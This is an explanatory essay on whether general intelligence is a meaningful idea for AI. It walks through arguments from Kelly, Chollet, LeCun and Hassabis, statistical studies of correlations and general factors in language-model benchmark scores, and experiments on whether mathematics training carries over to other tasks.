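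The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a similar case in a 2017 essay on what he called the myth of a superhuman AI. He argued that there is no ladder of intelligence, just as there is no ladder of evolution with humans at the top. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but this does not put squirrels above us. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He also predicted that no single AI would do everything better than people. He noted that after 200 years of industry, machines can outrun and outlift us, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

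*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, accepts that intelligence may have many sides but argues that comparison is still meaningful. Its example is playing centre field in baseball, which takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every professional centre fielder is far better at it than the author, because they are better at each of those skills.

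Two invented machines show how far this reply goes. The scores are out of 100.

| | Arithmetic | Writing | Planning | Handling objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 30 | 60 | 55 | 80 |
| Machine A | 99 | 70 | 65 | 85 |
| Machine B | 99 | 90 | 70 | 10 |

Machine A scores higher than the person in every column, so it comes out ahead whatever the weights. "Smarter than this person" therefore has a clear meaning for A, at least on these four abilities, and Kelly was wrong to call such claims meaningless. For Machine B, there is no fact about which is smarter until someone chooses the weights. With equal weights, B averages 67 and the person 56, but the person comes out ahead if handling objects gets more than about 35% of the weight and the other three abilities share the rest equally.

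Both machines score 99 in arithmetic. Someone who knew only that score could not tell whether they were dealing with A or B.

The reply also fails to refute Kelly's prediction, because beating people at every ability gets harder as the number of abilities grows. Suppose a machine has a 90% chance of beating people at each ability, independently of the others. Its chance of beating them at all four abilities in the table is 66%. For 20 abilities the chance is 12%, and for 100 it is about 1 in 38,000. But if a machine that beat people at one ability always beat them at the rest, the chance would be 90% for any number of abilities. So a machine's chance of surpassing people at everything depends on the correlations between abilities, as the argument about weights does.

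One reader of the CITP post objected that nobody has a list of the skills intelligence requires, whereas the skills a centre fielder needs are well known. This is a problem for anyone who claims that a machine is better at everything, since a critic can always add another ability. It matters less in practice, because a machine that was better than people at all the work anyone pays for would change the world just as much even if it remained bad at other things.

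### Skill and the ability to acquire it

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that test scores measure the wrong thing. A score shows how skilled a system is at a task, but he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his measure gives a system credit for each task it masters in proportion to

*generalisation difficulty* ÷ (*priors* + *experience*)

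Priors are the relevant knowledge the system's builders put into it, and experience is the practice it has had. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what those two cover. If two systems do equally well on an equally unfamiliar task, but one needed ten times as much built-in knowledge and practice, that system gets a tenth of the credit.

Chollet argued that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task by adding knowledge or practice. Deep Blue's engineers gave it built-in knowledge of chess and a very fast chip, while AlphaZero's had it play tens of millions of games. OpenAI's Dota 2 program practised for the equivalent of about 45,000 years. It won 99.4% of its games against the public over four days, but a few teams found ways to beat it repeatedly, with far less practice than the program had.

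Skill gained through extensive practice on one task is weak evidence of a system's other abilities. Suppose two systems both score 90% at a game, one after 100 hours of practice and the other after 10,000. The one that needed 100 hours will probably do much better at a new game if each has a week to learn it. Only the amount of practice shows this difference, and people who report superhuman results often mention it in passing, if at all.

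This reasoning applies less well to other systems. As AlphaZero showed, a company that can train a system to superhuman skill at one game can probably do the same for another game that is equally easy to simulate.

Language models complicate the distinction further, because their developers gave them skill at a huge number of tasks at once. Chilson and Schwitzgebel relate Chollet's distinction to psychologists' distinction between crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill, and fluid intelligence, which is flexible reasoning about new problems. They doubt that anyone can weigh one against the other without arbitrary choices. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and prominent critic of language models, thinks only fluid intelligence counts. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that he considered current language models unintelligent because he defines real intelligence as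 the ability to solve new problems without prior training. That definition is defensible, but a model with enough accumulated skill can do a great many jobs without meeting it.

### Humans and other species

Much of the debate about whether human intelligence is one thing or many concerns differences between people, such as whether those who are good with words also tend to be good with numbers. Someone who believes in general intelligence can object that people all have much the same kind of brain, so studying how they differ will miss whatever they have in common. An inventor who wanted to build the first aeroplane would have learned more from asking how pigeons stay in the air than from asking why some fly faster than others.

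Comparing species, however, suggests that humans have a broad mental advantage. Beavers build dams and bees build hives largely by instinct, while people learned to build both kinds of structure, as well as bridges and space probes, and to compose symphonies. Natural selection cannot have prepared our ancestors for each of these tasks separately. Chimpanzees, our close relatives, have brains about a third the size of ours and do none of these things. The simplest explanation is that these activities require much of the same mental work, and that some set of changes made humans better at all of it.

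If this is right, tasks that look unrelated may be close together for a system that has learned to do the work they share, though how close will vary. A program that can drive a blue car can almost certainly drive a red one, whereas a program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly may be no use for anything else.

The objection counts against the view that "general intelligence" is only a label for an arbitrary collection of skills, but it gives weaker support to predictions about machines. Humans acquired their broad abilities once, in a single lineage, building on the eyesight, movement and social instincts that other primates already had. Engineers might build a system with comparable breadth but without those older traits.

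### LeCun, Hassabis and the case for adaptability

In December 2025, LeCun and Hassabis argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that the concept makes no sense, because people use it to mean human-level intelligence and human intelligence is highly specialised. He said we only think of ourselves as general, and cited chess as evidence that we are not. Humans are terrible at chess compared with machines, he argued, because we lack the speed and memory to explore enough possible moves.

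Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, but argued that brains and the large models behind today's AI are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation. Such a system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, let alone play it as well as Magnus Carlsen. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

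LeCun answered at more length in a paper he co-wrote, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). He and his colleagues argue that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, its time, memory and attention are limited, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say people feel general because they cannot see their own blind spots.

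Both arguments prove too much, and neither addresses what people usually want to know, which is whether a system that does well at some of the tasks they care about will do well at the rest. An ordinary laptop is also approximately a Turing machine, and nobody thinks that gives it general intelligence. Most of the possible problems that humans cannot handle, such as memorising a particular list of a trillion random digits, are of no interest to anyone.

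Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to stop aiming for AGI. They say that a useful goal must be achievable, consistent and measurable, and that every popular definition of AGI fails at least one of these tests. For example, OpenAI's definition requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and they object that nobody could keep up with an ever-growing list of jobs to test. They propose a goal called superhuman adaptable intelligence, which is the ability to learn to exceed humans at anything humans can do, and also to learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills. Chollet's view is similar, but he would compare machines with people and still calls the result general.

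They also expect specialised systems to win, and doubt that one AI will ever be best at both predicting protein structures and folding laundry. Part of their argument rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose a program is given ten digits, each 0 or 1, and must guess the next. Among all possible sequences that start that way, half continue with 0 and half with 1, so every method of guessing is right half the time. But patterns in real data, such as language, weather and images, tend to continue, so a method that looks for them can beat random guessing in all three. The theorem rules out a system that is best at everything, but it does not rule out one that is very good at everything people care about.

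The practical evidence is mixed. AlphaFold supports Goldfeder and colleagues, since it was designed for one scientific problem and did far better than anything before it. Language models are evidence against them, because a single network now handles translation, programming and many other tasks that once needed separate programs. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that learning many tasks together helps when the tasks have a common structure but can hurt when they compete for the network's capacity. They also count it as specialisation when a large model sends each query to specialised parts of its network, as some do. This weakens their claim considerably, because a model with one part specialised for proteins and another for laundry would still be a single system that could do both.

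Measuring adaptability does not avoid the problem of weights either. Suppose one system learns a new writing task in 1 hour and a new manual task in 1,000 hours, while another takes 40 hours for each. The second system learns much faster by the ordinary average (40 hours against about 500), but the first is faster by the geometric mean, which multiplies the two times and takes the square root (about 32 hours against 40). Someone also has to decide which tasks are worth learning, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave that question open. As with test scores, a system's speed at learning some tasks predicts its speed at others well only if those speeds are correlated.

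## Do language models that do well on one benchmark do well on the others?

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. Hundreds of models have scores on the same benchmarks, so researchers can analyze them much as psychologists analyze people's scores on a set of tests. Nobody has measured how strongly abilities correlate across every kind of machine, though the disputes about weights, about beating people at everything and about adaptability all depend on it. The pattern among language models shows how they compare with one another, but it is easy to mistake it for a comparison with people.

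### Correlation and the positive manifold

Suppose that three language models take two tests. The first model scores 10 on test A and 60 on test B, the second scores 20 and 70, and the third scores 30 and 80. To calculate the correlation, first express each score as its distance from the average for that test, measured in standard deviations (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how spread out a set of numbers is). On both tests, the three models are at −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Then multiply each model's two distances together and take the average:

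*r* = average of (*z*ᴬ × *z*ᴮ)

The products are 1.5, 0 and 1.5, so *r* is 1, its highest possible value, and you can work out a model's exact position on one test from its position on the other. When *r* is 0, the best straight-line guess about one score is the same whatever the other score is. When *r* is negative, models that do better on one test tend to do worse on the other.

Correlations that sound high can leave a lot of uncertainty. If the correlation (*r*) between two tests is 0.9, knowing a model's score on one reduces the typical error in guessing its score on the other by a bit more than half. The reduction is about a third if *r* is 0.73 and only 13% if it is 0.5.

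In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on very different mental tests all correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between people's scores on a wide range of tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. Spearman explained the pattern by a general factor, a single dimension on which people differ and which affects all their scores. Psychologists still disagree about whether this factor is a real mental capacity or only a convenient summary, but the positive correlations are very well established.

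### Principal component analysis

Ten benchmarks have 45 pairwise correlations, too many to take in at once. Principal component analysis summarizes them by giving each benchmark a weight and adding up each model's weighted scores. It chooses the weights that make these totals, called the first component, differ as much as possible between models. Each later component does the same with the variation left over from the earlier ones.

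Researchers usually report the share of the variance that the first component captures, where variance is the square of the standard deviation. The share is easy to work out when every pair of benchmarks has the same positive correlation, *r*:

1. Put all *K* benchmarks on a scale where each has a variance of 1, so that the total variance is *K*.
2. The squares of the weights must add up to 1. Since the benchmarks are interchangeable, each gets the same weight, 1/√*K*.
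3. In the variance of the weighted total, each of the *K* benchmarks contributes 1/*K*, and each of the *K*(*K* − 1) ordered pairs contributes *r*/*K*. This adds up to 1 + (*K* − 1)*r*.
4. Divide by the total variance:

share = (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) ÷ *K*

With three benchmarks, the first component captures 87% of the variance if *r* is 0.8 and 47% if *r* is 0.2. The share also depends on how many benchmarks there are:

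| Correlation between each pair | 3 benchmarks | 10 benchmarks | 30 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 10% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 28% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 55% | 52% |
| 0.8 | 87% | 82% | 81% |

With three benchmarks, a first-component share of 47% means that the scores are only weakly related, not that there is a strong general factor. Real correlations are never all equal, so putting their average into the formula gives only the smallest share the first component could have.

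Chance also inflates the first component when there are few models, because even unrelated scores will correlate slightly. Researchers check for this with parallel analysis. They shuffle each benchmark's scores among the models thousands of times, which removes any real relationship between benchmarks, and keep a component only if it is larger than its counterpart in nearly all of the shuffled datasets.

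### Factor analysis

A component summarises everything in the scores, including the quirks of each benchmark. Factor analysis tries to separate what the benchmarks share from what is peculiar to each. With a single factor, it assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

*z* = λ*f* + *e*

where *f* is the model's level on the factor, λ (the "loading") is how strongly the benchmark depends on it, and *e* is everything else, including luck.

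On this assumption, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. The square of a benchmark's loading is the share of its variance that comes from the factor, and the average of these squares is the factor's share of the variance across all the benchmarks.

Factor analysis and principal component analysis can give very different percentages for the same data. If three benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.2, a single factor accounts for 20% of the variance in scores, while the first principal component accounts for 47%. Neither percentage explains why the scores correlate. A strong factor could come from a single ability inside the models or from developers working on everything at once.

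### Three factors or one?

An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), seemed to show that language models have several separate abilities. It analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public collection of benchmarks. Three factors described the scores best, and the researchers interpreted them as comprehension (33% of the variance), predicting the next word of a text (31%) and reasoning (17%).

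They concluded that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic". One reason to think so is that models given extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting ordinary text. However, the sample was very small for this kind of analysis, and the three factors did not reproduce the correlations well, scoring 0.70 on a common index of fit where researchers usually want at least 0.90. A second, Bayesian analysis, which handles small samples better, found much the same three groups of tasks.

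This result is weaker evidence against a general factor than it looks. The average correlation between the 27 tasks was 0.56, so by the formula a single component would capture at least 58% of the variance. Burnell and colleagues used rotation, a standard procedure that redistributes the shared variance so that each factor corresponds to a recognisable group of tasks. The variance common to all the tasks then appears as correlations between the factors. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with next-word prediction at 0.43. Reasoning and next-word prediction correlated at only 0.22, which could easily be due to chance with only 29 models.

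Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample, with 591 models. They started with 3,862 from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates. All 66 correlations between their 12 tests were positive, with an average of 0.73. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in typical human samples. They had also expected four narrower factors, for reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge, but found only one, which combined reading and knowledge.

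The comparison with people calls for caution for several reasons. Nine of the 12 tests came from a single multiple-choice exam, MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, and none tested spatial ability. Tests that share a format and cover similar material will correlate more than very different ones. Benchmarks are also much longer than human tests, so chance affects the scores less, which raises the correlations. When Ilić and Gignac used only their six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, closer to the 0.55 to 0.60 they give for the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test. Finally, the 591 models are not all independent cases. Many models on the site are modified versions of a few widely used ones, and the researchers removed duplicates mainly by comparing names and sizes.

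A more recent paper, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), found an even stronger factor in the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and parallel analysis did not support adding a second. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor, which implies that any two of them correlate at about 0.58 or more.

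The lowest figure comes from a broader set of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses the data behind its capabilities index, which combines 39 benchmarks, including tests of operating a computer, understanding videos and playing games. The first component captured about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. A much smaller second component, of borderline significance, mostly separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. By the formula, half the variance across 30 or 40 benchmarks corresponds to an average correlation just under 0.5, about the same as for people. So the variety of the benchmarks may explain much of the difference between these studies, and language models may be no more uniform than people.

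Even half may be slightly too high, because most models lacked scores on some benchmarks. Epoch AI kept models with at least eight scores and filled each gap using the five most similar models that had a score. This method assumes some of the regularity that the analysis is supposed to measure. Suppose a model is excellent at programming and science but bad at understanding videos, and nobody has tested it on videos. The models most similar to it will also be excellent at programming and science. If most of them are good with videos, the method gives this model a good video score too, and the data won't show its weakness.

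### Did reasoning models weaken the general factor?

A general factor found in one set of models may not appear in another. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tried to track the factor over time by collecting published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. He divided the models into four periods and compared the periods on four benchmarks: MMLU, grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming.

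| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the peak to every laboratory doing the same thing at the time, training larger models on more text. The last period begins with the first reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. By then, he thinks, laboratories had started to specialise, and this broke up the general factor.

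The 64% is very weak evidence because it comes from only four models. In an appendix, Krakauer says that parallel analysis cannot be applied to four models and four benchmarks, and calls the result a descriptive observation. For seven models, the appendix reports that when he shuffled the scores to make any relationship accidental, the first component still reached 64% about one time in twenty. Chance would produce a share that large more often with only four models. The four-model result therefore doesn't establish that a general factor survived or that a second one appeared.

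Krakauer got somewhat better evidence by adding a fifth benchmark, GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The first component's share was 92% for seven models in the second period and 77% for seven models in the third. Both shares were far larger than chance would produce, but this only shows that each group had a general factor. He didn't test whether the difference between the shares was larger than chance would produce, and with seven models in each group it might not be.

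The fall could also be real even if models have not become more specialised. Suppose that each benchmark score is the sum of a shared ability, with a standard deviation of 3, and a benchmark-specific part, with a standard deviation of 1. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 9 ÷ 10, or 0.9, and the first component of five benchmarks captures 92% of the variance. If the next group of models differ less in shared ability, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the benchmark-specific part stays the same, the correlation falls to 2.25 ÷ 3.25, or 0.69, and the first component's share falls to 75%. That is close to the fall that Krakauer found.

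This probably happened to some extent, since the average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which left less room for models to differ. In the extreme case, a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the leading models all score near the maximum. If they score between 96% and 98%, the remaining differences depend largely on luck and on mistakes in the answer key, so those differences will hardly correlate with anything. A benchmark so hard that every model scores close to zero has the same problem. Leading models have now saturated most of the benchmarks in this study, so repeating it with the same tests would reveal little about the models of 2026.

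Mixing old and new models has the opposite effect. Later models do better than early ones on every benchmark, so pooling them produces strong correlations even if models of the same age have little in common. Across all 19 models with complete scores on the five benchmarks, the first component captured 90% of the variance. After Krakauer subtracted the score that each model's release date would predict, it captured 77% of the variance that remained. All ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, with an average of 0.71. Progress over time therefore explains only part of the general factor.

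Some of his other evidence for specialisation is weaker than it appears. After removing the first component, he found that seven of the ten remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24, and concluded that models gain at one kind of task at the expense of another. But the arithmetic alone would produce negative correlations. If *K* benchmarks are equally correlated, every correlation left after this step is −1/(*K* − 1), which is −0.25 for five benchmarks. However, competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science at 0.59, and grade-school mathematics with programming at 0.53, which suggests two loose groups below the general factor.

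He also reports a "great rotation", in which the weights of the first component shifted by 6.4 degrees when one model, DeepSeek V3, was added to the sample. Two sets of weights that far apart have a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 would mean identical), so they would rank most models in almost the same order.

### Ability or size?

Larger models, meaning those with more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), tend to do better on most benchmarks, so a general factor might be only an indirect measure of size. In that case, a model's size might predict its law score just as well as its mathematics score does. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their factor and the number of parameters.

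In the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that this is what the general factor is. Construct validity is whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to. The thesis has by far the largest sample of these studies, with 4,395 openly available models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles that were difficult for earlier language models.

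All the tasks correlated positively, at 0.64 on average, but the correlations varied widely between pairs. Answering questions about a table of penguins correlated at 0.93 with answering questions about a list of coloured objects. Judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible correlated at only 0.11 with working out who was telling the truth in a chain of claims. Ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance. A curve based on the number of parameters accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor. When Kearns built a model of the scores that included size explicitly, the dominant factor split into three smaller ones. Kearns concluded that the dominant factor had been an illusion that reflected model size.

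The thesis's own results do not support a conclusion that strong. Size accounts for 47% of the differences in those results, which leaves more than half unexplained. After Kearns removed the effect of size from every task, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as high as the average correlation between people's test scores.

The dominant factor split because the new model transformed the scores, and including size made almost no difference. Ordinary factor analysis doesn't include size or transform the scores. The new model transformed them because a language model can't score above 100% and even a bad one gets some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. When Kearns used the transformation without any information about size, the three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance. Adding size changed this to 41%, 36% and 14%.

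The most useful evidence comes from a test in which Kearns left out one task at a time and predicted how the models would do on it. Predictions from the number of parameters alone had an average squared error of 3.56, compared with 1.47 for predictions from the first few principal components of the other tasks and 1.16 for the new model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, but both predicted better than the number of parameters on all 19 tasks. A model's scores on other tasks therefore provide a good deal of information beyond its size.

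The factor can reflect both a model's size and its ability. If a larger network makes a model better at most tasks, then the factor measures something about what models can do, and size is one of its causes. Two models with the same number of parameters can still differ greatly in ability because of how much text they learned from and how their developers trained them afterwards.

### A perfect correlation with an inhuman profile

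These studies compare models only with other models, so a model's capability profile could look nothing like a human's, however strong the general factor is.

The three models at the start of this section show why. Suppose people take the same two tests and score 90 on A and 50 on B.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 10 | 60 |
| Second model | 20 | 70 |
| Third model | 30 | 80 |
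| People | 90 | 50 |

The correlation across the models is still 1, and a single component captures all of the variance. Yet every model is far worse than people at A and better than people at B. The third model, for example, beats people at B but scores only a third as much as they do at A, so even a perfect correlation between two tests doesn't imply that a model that beats people at one will beat them at the other.

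The mistake comes from ignoring that the correlation contains no information about how hard each test is for models in general, because calculating it begins by subtracting each test's average score. If every model scored 65 points more on test A, the correlation would still be 1, even though the third model would then score 95 on A and beat people at both tests. The correlation does support predictions about similar models. For example, a fourth model that scored 25 on A would probably score about 75 on B.

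Even that prediction would hold only until models reached the maximum score on B. If the pattern continued, a model that scored 50 on A would score 100 on B. Further progress on A would then leave scores on B unchanged, and the correlation would weaken just as models began to approach human performance on A.

Haznitrama and colleagues found something similar with real tests. Although the scores of their 156 models showed a strong general factor, ten leading models often failed at different parts of the same tasks than a small group of people did. In one task, which involves searching boxes for hidden tokens, people mainly had trouble remembering which boxes they had already opened. Some models did very badly on a hard version with pictures even though they had a full record of their earlier moves.

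### Which tests and systems are missing

A general factor also depends on which tests researchers include. Haznitrama and colleagues gave their ten models a version of Raven's matrices, puzzles that involve choosing the picture that completes a pattern. Scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, though with so few models, the true correlation could be much higher. An analysis of standard benchmarks could easily omit a test like this, and readers then couldn't tell from the results that the general factor did not extend to it.

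Leaving out specialised systems affects the correlation even more. Suppose test A is a set of chess problems and test B is a writing test. Adding a chess program that scores 100 on A and 0 on B to the three models changes the correlation from 1 to −0.91.

The studies include no such programs, and for the most part they could not have. A chess program cannot read the questions in MMLU, so it has no score there, and the usual rules for missing scores exclude it. Burnell and colleagues kept only models that had missed fewer than three tasks, and Krakauer's main results use only models with complete scores. These rules are sensible for studying language models. But they mean that the positive manifold is a finding about systems built to attempt all kinds of tasks, so it would not have helped anyone predict what else AlphaGo could do.

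Some language models have scores on every test but are too specialised to fit the pattern. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024) tested dozens of models on eight sets of tasks in Danish, including answering questions from Denmark's citizenship test, summarising news articles and judging the mood of tweets. The first component captured 75% of the variance. (The abstract says that one factor explains 95%, presumably of only the variance that the tasks share.) But one very small model, made specially for Danish, did well at writing the language and failed at knowledge and understanding, so its writing would have misled anyone who relied on the general pattern to predict its other scores.

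Scores on different benchmarks may be less closely correlated when the benchmarks are in different languages. Holm and colleagues compared their overall Danish ranking with two sets of English benchmarks and found a correlation of only about 0.5 with each. The Danish ranking shared just 12 models with one set and 15 with the other, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.8.

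## Why do benchmark scores move together?

The general factor describes how language models' scores vary together but does not explain why. The explanation matters most for tasks that no benchmark covers, because the main candidate explanations lead to different predictions for those tasks.

| Explanation | Why scores rise together | What to expect on an unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|
| One underlying ability | Every task draws on it | Models that lead on existing benchmarks also lead here |
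| More computation and data | Each task separately gets easier as models grow | Models with the most training lead |
| Overlapping training text | Models that learn more of the same text improve at everything it covers | Good results if the text covers something similar, poor ones if not |
| Separate investment | Developers pay to improve many skills at once | Little progress until a developer pays for it |

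More than one of these explanations could be true. Differences in model size cannot explain all of the correlation between Kearns's tasks, since most of it remained with those differences removed, but size is only part of the computation and data that go into a model.

### Spearman and Thomson

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people for more than a century. Spearman thought the general factor reflected something real, a kind of mental energy that every test draws on. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed that the same correlations could arise without it. He proposed that the mind contains many small, independent elements and that each test draws on a random sample of them, so two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

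Suppose there are *N* elements, which vary equally between people. One test uses a fraction *a* of them and another uses a fraction *b*, so they share about *abN*. Their correlation is then

*r* = *abN* ÷ √(*aN* × *bN*) = √*a* × √*b*

If each test uses half of the elements, the correlation is 0.5, close to the human average. The average of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found among language models would mean that each test uses nearly three-quarters of them. The formula is also a product of two loadings, √*a* and √*b*, as factor analysis assumes when there is a single factor. Scores from Thomson's model of the mind would therefore fit a single general factor perfectly, even though the model contains no general ability.

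Krakauer applies this distinction to language models. The general factor is closer to a cause if the models' scores correlate because they share a mechanism, such as the transformer design, and closer to a summary if the scores correlate because the models share training text or because later models are better at everything. To find out which, he removed the general factor in two successive periods and compared what was left. Four of the six pairs of benchmarks had negative correlations in both periods, which he took as a sign of real divisions within the models. But this is weak evidence, because removing a general factor tends to leave negative correlations anyway.

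Training a model on one task and testing it on another is more informative than the correlation alone. Suppose two tests each use 500 of 1,000 elements and share 250, and practice on the first test strengthens all 500 of its elements equally. The score on the second test would then rise half as much as the score on the first. If practice instead raised a single ability behind both tests, both scores would rise equally. If the tests shared nothing and their scores correlated only because well-funded developers worked on both, the second score would not rise.

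### Epoch AI's two worlds

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and improving one takes completely different work from improving another. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

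Benchmark scores would look much the same whether they move together for contingent or deep reasons. AlphaGo fits the contingent explanation, and the early language models that overtook specialised programs fit the deep one.

Epoch AI's author sees a small sign of the contingent world in the second component of the scores. It has positive weights on tests of long computer tasks, such as office work or building a factory in the video game Factorio. Its weights are negative on tests of video and image understanding and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. This combination puzzled the author until a colleague recognised it as typical of Claude models. The five models that scored highest on the component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

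Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps. That work did not make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics, though it should have if a single ability determined performance on every task.

The author nevertheless calls this weak evidence. The component is only borderline significant, and general capability plus noise already describes the scores fairly well. The link to Anthropic's priorities also relies on the public's impression of the company. The author thinks developers' spending is better evidence. Developers invest heavily in specialised data, including practice environments for particular industries, which would be a strange use of money if general training improved everything. Even that is inconclusive, because practice in one industry might help in many others.

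### Training on mathematics alone

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 openly available models trained to reason. Many were better at mathematics than the models they were built from but no better at other tasks. The models differed in too many ways to isolate the cause, so the researchers ran their own experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba.

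The researchers used only mathematics problems and compared two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions, and a program rewarded correct answers.

Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on the AIME, an American mathematics contest, from 13.0% to 55.7%. It also raised the model's programming score from 29.7% to 40.6% and its graduate-level science score from 42.6% to 57.7%. Supervised fine-tuning did nearly as well in mathematics (52.0%) and science (55.9%), but it lowered the programming score to 21.9% and the score for following instructions from 69.2% to 42.3%.

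Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain outside mathematics by the average relative gain in mathematics. For reinforcement learning, they put transfer to other reasoning tasks at about 80%, which is probably far too high. Most of it comes from ACPBench, a planning test on which they recorded a starting score of only 10.7%. Another group later measured 54.3% for the same starting model. Without ACPBench, the figure is about 15%.

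In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, that group (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same mathematics problems. Some of their results are below, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Qwen at start | Qwen, supervised | Qwen, reinforcement | Gemma at start | Gemma, supervised | Gemma, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 28.4 |
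| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 30.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 49.6 | 65.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |

After reinforcement learning on mathematics, Qwen improved at programming, science and planning but got worse at following instructions and using tools. Gemma got worse at science and planning but better at using tools, though it had gained only 2.5 points on the AIME and so had little improvement to transfer. These results fit neither a single ability, which should have raised every score, nor completely separate skills, which should have left every score outside mathematics unchanged.

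Supervised fine-tuning gave larger gains in mathematics and much larger losses elsewhere, especially for Gemma. Cheng, Huang and colleagues point out that a larger Qwen model had written the training solutions, so they suited Qwen better. Some of the losses may reflect answer formatting rather than reduced ability. The supervised Qwen model improved by nearly 14 points on GPQA Diamond but scored zero on another science benchmark, probably because it had stopped giving answers in a form that benchmark's grader could read.

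### Why training on one subject can help or hurt another

Cheng, Huang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mostly changes which strategies a model prefers. Suppose that on some new task a model uses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and that mathematics training has rewarded A and B on similar-looking problems. In their simplified mathematical model, C disappears while A and B keep their relative shares, so A rises to 62.5% and B to 37.5%. What happens on the new task depends on which strategies work there:

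| Strategies that work | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 50% | 62.5% |
| B and C | 50% | 37.5% |
| C only | 20% | 0% |

The same training can therefore help one task and ruin another. The researchers built this mathematical model after comparing how Qwen solved 240 questions before and after mathematics training. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but about 13% of Qwen's answers after training used a strategy that it had not used in 16 attempts at the same question before training. The researchers' model resembles Thomson's account more than Spearman's, with strategies as the shared elements, although Thomson's elements could not interfere with each other.

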